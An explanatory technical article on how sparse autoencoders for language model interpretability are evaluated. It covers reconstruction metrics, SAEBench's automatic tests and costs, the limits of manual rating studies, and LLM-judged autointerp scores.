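# Automated benchmarks for sparse autoencoders: what they measure and where evaluation by hand falls short

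## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it is usually scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the larger model as a short list of active units, chosen from thousands or millions, and then rebuilds the original state from that list. Researchers hope each unit will track something a person can name, such as text in French or a reference to a court case. SAEs are a popular tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of them in language processing alone. There is little agreement, however, on how to tell a good SAE from a bad one.

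### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The vector at a middle layer therefore contains the information that earlier layers have computed about that token. In Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model that SAE researchers often use, the vector has 2,304 entries.

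Those entries are hard to interpret one at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that the residual stream's coordinate axes are not special, because one could rotate them, reverse the rotation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. Neurons inside a layer do have special axes, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues propose that this happens because of superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. An n-dimensional space has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, since one active feature looks like weak activity in others,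 but a network can tolerate this as long as few features are present at once. In one of their small test networks, with five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

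If superposition does hold in language models, an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, and one can try to recover the set. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, illustrate this with the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE looks for such directions without any labels. Given an activation vector $x$, the basic version computes

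$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $W_E$ and $b_E$ are the weights and biases of the encoder, and $W_D$ and $b_D$ are those of the decoder. The vector $h$ is long and mostly zeros. Each of its entries is a latent. Many papers call it a "feature" instead, which blurs the difference between the unit that the SAE learned and the property of the text that people hope it tracks; Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the two words apart for that reason. Every latent owns one column of $W_D$, its decoder direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is simply the bias plus each active latent's value times its direction.

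Two numbers describe the size of an SAE. Its width is the number of latents it has, usually many times the number of dimensions in $x$. For example, a factor of 32 on Gemma-2-2B gives 73,728 latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. Width can overstate an SAE's effective size, because some latents never become active. The paper reports that up to 90% of latents were inactive in this way without countermeasures, and 7% in its largest SAE with them. L0 is the average number of latents that are active on a token. An SAE with a width of 65,000 and an L0 of 50 describes each token with about 50 non-zero numbers.

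Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the L1 norm of $h$, which is the sum of the latents' values, since none of them is negative. λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a sparser description. Penalising L0 itself would be more natural, but Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, consider that impractical for training because a count is not differentiable and minimising it directly is computationally intractable. The L1 norm is a tractable substitute, but it has two side effects. The first is that the trainer has to fix the length of the decoder directions. Otherwise, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language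 Models*, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the directions longer and the latent values smaller. The second is shrinkage. For a single active latent with a direction of length one and an ideal value of $a$, minimising $(a-h)^2 + \lambda h$ gives $h = a - \lambda/2$, which is too small by λ/2 however strongly the underlying feature is present.

Evaluations of SAEs rely on two further operations, probing and ablation. A probe is a simple classifier, typically logistic regression, that researchers train on activations or latents to detect a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in an easily readable form, but the language model may not use it. Ablation means setting chosen latents to zero to see what changes. Cunningham and colleagues found that ablating a latent active on apostrophes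 mainly reduced the weight the model gave to "s" as the next token, roughly as expected for a latent involved in "let's" and possessives.

Ablation has a trap in it. If the experimenter swaps $x$ for the edited reconstruction, the swap also discards everything that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and the measured effect mixes the two. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

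$$x' = x + W_D(h' - h)$$

where $h'$ is the edited list of latent values.

### The variants

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven SAE designs using *SAEBench*, a suite of eight automatic metrics. Six of the designs differ mainly in how they select which latents stay active.

- ReLU is the basic design above, with the L1 penalty.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token and zeroes the rest, which sets L0 directly and removes the need for a penalty.
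- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens get more latents than others, and switches to a fixed threshold after training.
- Gated SAEs decide whether a latent is on separately from how large its value is, which counters shrinkage.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged and zeroes everything below.
- P-anneal starts with the L1 penalty and gradually turns it into a sum of $h^p$, with p falling from 1 to 0.2 during training, so that the penalty comes closer to a plain count.

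The seventh, the Matryoshka SAE, changes what the latents have to achieve. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that concepts form hierarchies, which the sparsity penalty doesn't take into account. For example, an SAE with one latent for punctuation marks and another for commas has to activate both on every comma. It can activate just one if it drops the general latent and keeps separate ones for commas, periods and question marks. In feature absorption, a partial version of the same problem, the general latent remains but doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover.

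The Matryoshka design works against this by ordering the latents and choosing a series of cut-offs $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the full width. The loss is then a sum of reconstruction errors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \|x - (W_D^{(1..m_i)} h^{(1..m_i)} + b_D)\|_2^2$$

plus a small auxiliary term. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on. Early latents carry the load in every one of these reconstructions, so they tend to become general. Later ones can specialise, and since the early latents must cope without them, there is little to gain from handing a general latent's cases to a specialised one. The extra demands cost a little accuracy in the full reconstruction. The version in SAEBench combines this loss with BatchTopK.

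### What people want from an SAE

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses, so an SAE cannot be checked against known answers the way an image classifier can be checked against labelled images. The term "feature" is itself hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it would not help anyone draw up a list. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues concede that they do not know what a gold-standard set of latents would look like.

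In the absence of an answer key, researchers name properties that a good SAE ought to have. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines quality as the degree to which latent directions line up with semantically meaningful features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues break the idea into four parts:

- Each latent should correspond to one concept, so that a person looking for "French" finds it in one place.
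- The latents should be readable, meaning that someone can write down when a given latent is active and be right about new text.
- The reconstruction should be faithful, in that the language model behaves much the same when it runs on $\hat{x}$ as when it runs on $x$.
- Independent concepts should be separable, so that an experimenter can remove gender from a representation and leave profession intact.

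An SAE can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a handful of latents for commas and line breaks would be very readable but reconstruct almost nothing. None of the four properties has an agreed direct measurement, so researchers use proxy metrics, which are scores that stand in for the quality they care about.

### Reconstruction at a given L0

Faithfulness is the easiest of the four to measure, and training already optimises something close to it. The standard way to compare two SAE designs is therefore to train each at a range of L0 values, plot reconstruction quality against L0, and prefer the one with the better curve. According to Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, this curve guided most of the improvements to the original ReLU design.

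Reconstruction errors are only comparable at the same L0, because more active latents make reconstruction easier. Gao and colleagues note that it becomes trivial once L0 approaches the number of dimensions in $x$. They also warn against comparing errors across widths, since a wider SAE has more directions to choose from and can reach a lower error without having learned anything better.

For reconstruction quality itself there are two kinds of score. The first looks only at the activations. Explained variance is

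$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always outputs the average activation. It remains in routine use: *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which evaluates SAEs for two Qwen3 models, has it as a secondary metric, with the caveat that it ignores the effect of errors on the language model.

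Reconstruction errors of the same size can affect a language model's predictions very differently, depending on their direction. A LessWrong post, *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, compared SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the true activation. The reconstructions disturbed the model's next-token predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much. SAEs can also rank differently on reconstruction than on the language model's own loss. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), BatchTopK had better reconstruction than JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, but beat it on the model's loss only at the sparsest setting, k = 16.

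The second kind of score deals with this by running the language model on the reconstruction. Loss recovered needs three measurements of cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts the next token: $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the untouched model, $H^*$ with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and $H_0$ with zeros in place of $x$. The score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three losses are 2.5, 2.8 and 10 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Then the score is (2.8 − 10)/(2.5 − 10) = 7.2/7.5 = 0.96. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. Even with this nearly perfect score, the extra 0.3 nats raises perplexity by 35%, from 12.2 to 16.4.

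The score can be high even when an SAE does substantial damage because of $H_0$. Zeroing the residual stream damages a language model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, and a higher $H_0$ raises the score. If the zeroed model in the example had a loss of 20, the same SAE doing the same damage would score 0.98. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet the loss with the SAE in place was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer to report the compute figure for that reason. Loss recovered means very little as an absolute grade, but it is still fine for ranking SAEs on the same layer of the same model with the same text, where $H_{\text{orig}}$ and $H_0$ are shared and only $H^*$ varies.

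### Why a good curve is not enough

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues call the curve of reconstruction against sparsity "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary because an SAE that loses much of the information the language model uses has latents that cannot account for the model's behaviour, even if they look easy to interpret.

A limiting case, which Gao and colleagues described in a 2024 footnote, shows why the curve is not sufficient. An SAE of unlimited width with an L0 of 1 can give every possible direction in activation space its own latent. For any $x$, exactly one latent is active, its decoder direction points along $x$, and its value is the length of $x$. The error is zero, loss recovered is 1, and no other SAE can beat it at any L0. But this SAE is a lookup table and explains nothing. "Canada" in one sentence and "Canada" in the next activate different latents, with no latent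 in common to mark that both are countries.

The same pressure that acts on an SAE of unlimited width also acts at ordinary widths. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of "red" and "triangle", two features that often occur together. An SAE can represent a red triangle with two latents, or with a single "red triangle" latent that reconstructs it equally well. If the two directions are perpendicular and both values are 1, merging them cuts the number of active latents from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2λ to about 1.4λ. Training therefore favours the merged latent, and merging also improves the SAE's score on the curve, even if the language model treats colour and shape as entirely separate.

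Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extended the argument to a case where the right answer is known. They generated artificial activations from 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average, and built an SAE by hand whose latents match those features exactly. When they restricted this correct SAE to an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for an SAE trained at that L0. With only 5 latents available for 11 features, the trained SAE reduces its error by mixing features that often occur together into each latent. This helps it reconstruct features that have no latent of their own on that input, but the latents no longer represent single features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the error, so training that starts from it moves away.

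This result bears on whether good reconstruction is necessary, as well as whether it is sufficient. At an L0 of 5, someone choosing by the curve would reject the correct SAE and keep the wrong one. Good reconstruction is a fair requirement only if L0 is high enough for the features actually present, and nobody knows how high that is in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Their evidence for this is less direct than the toy result, since it comes from a proxy they devised and from probing scores on real models.

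Setting L0 correctly does not make the score reliable either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave four SAE designs the correct width and L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. This is a harsh test, with far more directions than dimensions, and TopK's success in it probably doesn't mean that TopK is better in general. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another synthetic experiment, in which the number of active features varied between inputs and TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k went from 20 to 50.

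Korznikov and colleagues then made some features common and most rare, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. TopK now recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four.

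## Evaluation by hand: what it shows, what it costs and what it misses

The most direct way to find out whether an SAE's latents mean anything is to read the text that activates them. A rater reads passages on which one latent is active, with the activating tokens highlighted, and often also sees which next tokens the latent makes more likely. The rater writes down what the highlighted tokens have in common, then grades how well that description fits. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, judged their own SAE this way and wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. Two later studies used the same method to test whether new SAE designs produce latents that are easier to interpret.

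### Three rating studies

Bricken and colleagues worked with a transformer small enough to have a single layer. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the activations of its 512 neurons, and asked whether the latents were more readable than the neurons. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, did all the rating, without knowing which items were latents and which were neurons. For each item he settled on an interpretation and then awarded points:

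- up to 3 for his confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the most strongly activating tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well the next tokens that the item promotes fitted it, with a separate point available if some did not fit but had clearly weaker effects
- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation was.

The maximum score is 14, because an item with full marks for promoted tokens has no misfits and can't earn the separate point. To score different levels of activation separately, Jermyn divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, sampled from them, and checked each sampled interval against his overall interpretation. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, so for a typical neuron he could not form a hypothesis.

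The study is good evidence that latents are easier to read than neurons, at least in a very small model. It compared latents only with neurons, so it can't show which SAE design is best.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) compared Gated SAEs with basic ReLU SAEs on two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Five raters graded 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven graded 192 from Gemma-7B. The latents came in random order, and the raters did not know which SAE, layer or part of the model each one belonged to. The exception was the latents from Gemma's attention layers, which raters saw as a separate batch because of a debugging problem. For each latent, the rater looked for an explanation, particularly for the strongest activations, and then answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether the latent was interpretable.

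Each rater judged latents of both designs from every layer and site, so the analysis could compare grades in pairs, and a strict rater would lower both designs' grades equally. With No scored as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26, and the p-value was 0.06. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated latents are at least comparable to the baseline, but did not claim they are better.

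Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, repeated the exercise with JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. They chose 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, each with a width of 131,000, covering three layers, three sites in each layer, and L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, 405 in all, again without knowing which design it came from. This time they judged whether the latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. The grades were similar for all three designs.

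So neither of the studies that compared architectures could separate one from another.

### How many latents a comparison needs

The designs may still differ, because the samples were too small to detect anything but a large gap. The confidence interval in the Gated study implies a standard error of about 0.08 points for its 171 pairs. If the true difference is 0.13, a rough calculation suggests that a study would need about 390 pairs, or 780 latents, for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. That study would compare only two designs, averaged over all layers and sites. SAEBench covers seven designs, so there are 21 possible comparisons.

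In the JumpReLU study, raters graded 135 latents per design. If roughly half of a design's latents get a Yes, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points for that design and about 12 for the difference between two designs. With only five latents graded per SAE, the grades are close to useless for judging a single SAE. If four of the five get a Yes, the true share of that SAE's latents that would get a Yes could plausibly be anything from 28% to 99%.

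The precision of an average grade depends on how many latents the raters read and hardly at all on how many they leave unread, so it matters little that five latents are only 0.004% of 131,000. The width matters more when a problem is confined to a few latents, as it was in the same study. *Jumping Ahead* established by counting activations that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. Earlier work had found that such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of the latents in any of the SAEs, so a random sample of 405 would contain at most 0.24 of them on average. The raters probably never saw one, even though this was a known difference between the designs.

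### Why the strongest examples mislead

A larger sample would not help if raters see the wrong passages. Raters usually see the passages that activate a latent most strongly, since these tend to show the clearest pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this choice can be badly misleading. They collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron they studied in BERT, an older language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

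Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Someone who used only one collection could easily have written a confident description that failed on another.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then tried random directions in BERT's activation space, with no particular reason to expect them to be meaningful. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of sets made up of random sentences. Random directions show patterns partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to one another and have something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so what these sentences have in common changes from one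 collection to the next.

These results are about BERT's neurons. SAE latents may well have less of this problem, but a rater who sees only the top ten examples can't tell. Many neurons that respond to several things seem to respond to only one when the rater sees only the strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues decided that their earlier work had paid too much attention to the top of the range, so they used activation intervals. They still found some of this problem in SAE latents. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, and 98% of the tokens are Arabic when its activation is above 5, but only 25% are when it is barely active.

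The JumpReLU raters also saw examples from the whole range of activations. The Gated study gave more weight to the strongest activations, so its grades are probably more affected by the illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets, which would help but would multiply the amount raters have to read.

### Disagreement and reproducibility

In the BERT study, the two annotators disagreed about whether there was a pattern in 8% of the sets for neurons, 18% of those for random directions and 38% of those made up of random sentences. Two people will often agree by chance if both usually give the same answer. On the random directions, the annotators answered "pattern" 91% of the time. Two people who answered "pattern" at that rate without reading the sentences would agree in about 83% of cases, and the annotators agreed in 82%. On the neurons, agreement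 was above chance, at 92% against an expected 73%. The samples are small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), but they suggest that readers agree on clear cases and are close to guessing on the others.

None of the three SAE studies reported a measure of agreement between raters. Jermyn worked alone, and in the other two studies each latent seems to have had a single rater. Pairing corrects for a rater who is consistently strict, but it cannot show whether a second person would have given the same latent the same grade.

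Another team would also have trouble reproducing or extending the grades. Raters in one study used a 14-point scale, those in another judged whether a latent was interpretable, and those in the third judged whether it was mostly monosemantic, so the results are not on a common scale. Grades may also depend on the rater's patience, since Bricken and colleagues mention latents that made no sense at first but became understandable on closer inspection. To add a new SAE design to the JumpReLU comparison, a team would need the same five people to grade it in the same way as before, or would have to grade the old SAEs again.

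### What a good description leaves out

Even a careful rater with plenty of time would learn only part of what matters about a latent by reading the passages on which it is active. The rater can check whether the description fits those passages, but not how often the concept appears when the latent is inactive, because the sample leaves those passages out.

Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active, so "Arabic script" describes the latent well. But in a random sample of text, the latent was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where a different latent was active instead. Bricken and colleagues could find these gaps because Arabic has its own characters, which a program can search for without using the SAE. Most concepts have no such marker. In the SAEBench paper,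 Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S which is active on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%. A rater who read only its activating examples would see none of the misses and could reasonably give it full marks.

A latent can also be easy to interpret but play no part in what the language model does. An SAE learns from activations alone, so a latent may pick up a regularity in the text that later layers don't use. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the entries of their transformer's weight matrices, which destroys what the model had learned. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". These latents are easy to describe correctly, but the shuffled network has no learned computation for them to take part in.

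Jermyn's rubric partly accounts for a latent's effect on the output, since up to 3 of the 14 points depend on the tokens that the latent promotes. In a one-layer model, those tokens are a reasonable guide to the effect because latents act almost directly on the output. In deeper models, later layers can change or cancel the effect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations do not test whether latents are causally meaningful in the model's computation. Testing this requires intervening on the model, as in SHIFT, where a person picks out the latents for an unwanted cue and ablates them to see whether a classifier improves.

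### What it costs

Bricken and colleagues call their procedure labour intensive and give that as the reason for the small sample. To get a sense of what reading would cost at the scale of SAEBench, suppose that:

- a rater needs one minute per latent, which is optimistic for anything like Jermyn's rubric
- each SAE gets a sample of 1,000 latents, the number that SAEBench uses for its own automatic test of readability
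- there are 200 SAEs to evaluate
- each latent has only one rater.

This comes to 200,000 minutes, or about 3,300 hours (83 working weeks of 40 hours). Measuring agreement requires a second rater, which would double the time. The 1,000 latents are still only a sample, and reading every latent in one SAE of width 65,000 would take about 1,100 hours.

Karvonen and colleagues set five requirements for SAEBench, most of which rule out human raters:

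- Diversity: the metrics should cover a broad range of SAE behaviour, since a single metric can hide trade-offs.
- Extensibility: the framework should have a standard structure, so that others can easily add new tests.
- Speed: a full evaluation should take no more than one to two hours per SAE.
- Automation: a single script should run everything.
- Reproducibility: all metrics should be deterministic and repeatable, so that comparisons between designs are fair.

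At one minute per latent, a rater could read 120 latents in the two hours that the speed requirement allows, far fewer than the 390 per design needed to detect a difference like the one in the Gated study.

The eight automatic evaluations take nearly two hours. Karvonen and colleagues timed them on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, using SAEs of width 16,000 for Gemma-2-2B. An experimenter does the setup work, such as computing the model's activations and training probes, once and reuses the results for other SAEs.

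| Evaluation | What it tests | Minutes per SAE | Setup minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact about an entity and leaving its others alone | 45 | 45 |
| Feature absorption | General latents that are silent on cases they should cover | 26 | 33 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous biology knowledge and keeping the rest | 10 | 33 |
| Core | L0, loss recovered and similar statistics | 9 | 0 |
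| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe latents and predict when they are active | 9 | 0 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | Removing an unwanted cue from a biased classifier | 6 | 22 |
| Sparse probing | Detecting a labelled concept from a few latents | 3 | 15 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | Disrupting one class's probe and sparing the others | 2 | 5 |
| Total | | 110 | 152 |

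(The setup entries add up to 153 because of rounding.)

The text next to this table in the paper gives totals of 65 minutes per SAE and 107 minutes for setup. Both are exactly 45 minutes lower than the table's totals, and 45 minutes is the RAVEL entry in each column. Karvonen and colleagues announced RAVEL as a late addition in their March 2025 update, and the abstract of the paper's first version, from the same month, still counted seven metrics. Most likely the table includes RAVEL and nobody updated the text, so the figures to use are 110 minutes per SAE and 152 minutes for setup.

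Evaluating 200 SAEs at 110 minutes each takes about 370 GPU-hours, or 15 days on one card, plus two and a half hours of setup for a language model. This is only an estimate, since the actual suite includes SAEs of width 4,000 and 65,000 and a second, smaller model. The total is also not directly comparable with the 3,300 hours of reading, because it covers eight evaluations and reading replaces only one of them. The closest equivalent to reading is automated interpretability, which takes 9 minutes per SAE, or 30 hours for the whole suite, plus fees for the language model that does the judging. On these assumptions, reading takes a person about 110 times as long.

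### What reading can still find

Speed is a good reason to automate a comparison of 200 SAEs, but a weaker one when the aim is to understand a particular latent. Bricken and colleagues wrote a program to recognise DNA sequences as strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and compared its output with the activity of a latent that seemed to respond to DNA. The correlation was 0.8, which would suggest a good latent with some errors. Then they read the examples on which the two disagreed. In all but two, the latent had correctly responded to a DNA sequence that the program missed, for instance because spaces separated groups of letters. An automatic score would have counted these cases as errors by the latent.

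Human judgement also did better than automated grading with the shuffled transformer. Jermyn's grades favoured the latents from the trained model, whereas a language model doing the same grading gave the latents from the shuffled one a higher median score. When Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide SAE training, they rejected a measure based on total information partly because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them. Other researchers may disagree with that impression, but someone has to read the latents at some point, or there is no reason to believe that a proxy metric is related to interpretability.

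Karvonen and colleagues list among SAEBench's limitations that its metrics may not reflect the "nuanced insights gained through manual investigation" of latents. They revised their own metric for feature absorption after manual inspection revealed patterns that the original version had missed.

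## Descriptions written and judged by language models

A person interpreting a latent by hand describes what it responds to and checks that description against text. Automated interpretability, or autointerp, uses language models for both steps. The autointerp score measures how accurately a language model, given only the description, predicts which texts activate the latent.

### From simulating activations to sorting passages

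Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 to explain neurons in GPT-2. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was active and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then received the description with a set of passages, and estimated on a scale from 0 to 10 how active the neuron would be on each token. They called this step simulation. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $\hat{a}_t$, over the tokens of all the passages together:

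$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Simulation is expensive, because the judge has to produce an estimate for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the cost of scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B at $18,700, or $3,600 with a shortcut that handles a whole passage at once. They also object that simulation concentrates on passages where the latent is active, which are less than 0.01% of the relevant text for an SAE latent. In their view a good description should work as a yes-or-no classifier that separates active passages from inactive ones. Their pipeline has three steps:

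1. Record the latents' activations on 10 million tokens of web text.
2. For each latent, show Llama 3.1 70B 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a description.
3. Give a judge the description, 100 passages that activate the latent (ten from each tenth of its activation range) and 100 that don't.

The judge does one of two tasks, detection or fuzzing. In detection, it predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in each unmarked passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge classifies them as fitting the description or not. If the description is about the "tight end" position in American football, the correct answer is yes for a passage with "tight end" marked and no for a passage about coaches with "about" and "men" marked. Detection costs $588 per 100,000 latents and fuzzing costs $676.

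Detection and fuzzing can give very different results. One latent's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb, but these verbs are so common that the description didn't help it pick out the passages that activated the latent. Across 800 descriptions, detection scores had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.73 with fuzzing scores and only 0.44 with simulation scores.

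### SAEBench's test and its floor

Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection, with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as both describer and judge. For each SAE they sample 1,000 latents, excluding any that never activate. The describer receives the sequences with the highest activations, plus others sampled with probability proportional to activation, which they call importance-weighted. The judge then receives the description and 14 shuffled, unmarked sequences: 10 random, 2 top-activating and 2 importance-weighted. It predicts which ones activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.

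If the score is plain accuracy and none of the random sequences activates the latent, a judge can ignore the description, answer "does not activate" for all 14 sequences, and get 10/14, or about 0.71. This figure isn't in the paper, but it follows from the make-up of the test set. A judge who knows that four sequences are active and picks four at random would do worse, averaging 0.59. Even so, a description has to score above 0.71 to show that it is of any use.

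The usable range is therefore about 0.29 wide, and a single latent can score only 0.71, 0.79, 0.86, 0.93 or 1. A score of 0.80 is only 30% of the way from the floor to a perfect result, and a gap of 0.05 between two SAEs is about a sixth of the range. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 would make such gaps look larger but no easier to detect, because it would stretch the noise by the same factor.

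The imbalance also affects which errors count. With sensitivity as the share of active sequences that the judge identifies, and specificity as the share of inactive ones that it correctly rejects,

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{4}{14}\,\text{sensitivity} + \tfrac{10}{14}\,\text{specificity}$$

Suppose one SAE's descriptions give a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98, and another's give 0.80 and 0.90. Both SAEs score 0.87, although the second one's descriptions miss half as many activations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, would be 0.79 for the first and 0.85 for the second, and uninformative descriptions would score about 0.5. Random descriptions got a median of 0.51 in Paulo and colleagues' test, which has equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

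### Agreement with people

The main evidence that these scores track human judgement comes from Paulo and colleagues. They asked people to rate how well a description fitted the active tokens in a passage, on a four-point scale, using 81 descriptions and 700 passages. The Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Karvonen and colleagues cite this result to support their own score, which is a kind of detection, so the relevant figure is 0.59. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.59 means that the score and the raters agree about 70% of the time on which of two randomly chosen latents has the better description, compared with 50% by guessing.

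The raters could see the description, so they were judging it more than the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, came closer to testing the latent. They gave people five passages, four of which activated the same latent, and asked them to find the odd one out. Across 56 latents, people's success rate correlated at 0.69 with the fuzzing score and 0.50 with the detection score. Neither study tested SAEBench's combination of judge and test set.

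A correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 is too low to trust the score of a single latent. Comparisons between SAEs are more reliable, because averaging over 1,000 latents removes most of the random error. Averaging does not remove errors shared by all the latents of one design, for instance if gpt-4o-mini does worse on very specific latents and one design produces more of them.

### SAEs against baselines, and against each other

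Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, with neurons, individual entries of the residual stream, and principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most). The SAEs scored significantly higher than all three. In their manual study, Bricken and colleagues also found latents far easier to interpret than neurons.

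The comparison is a little unfair to the baselines. A principal component is non-zero on almost every token, so there is no natural set of inactive passages for the judge to reject. Part of the SAEs' lead may therefore come from sparsity alone. Paulo and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and treating the rest as inactive. The neurons' scores rose but remained well below those of SAEs. Beating these baselines is also an easy test to pass, since SAEs trained on a language model with random weights also beat the residual-stream baseline by a wide margin.

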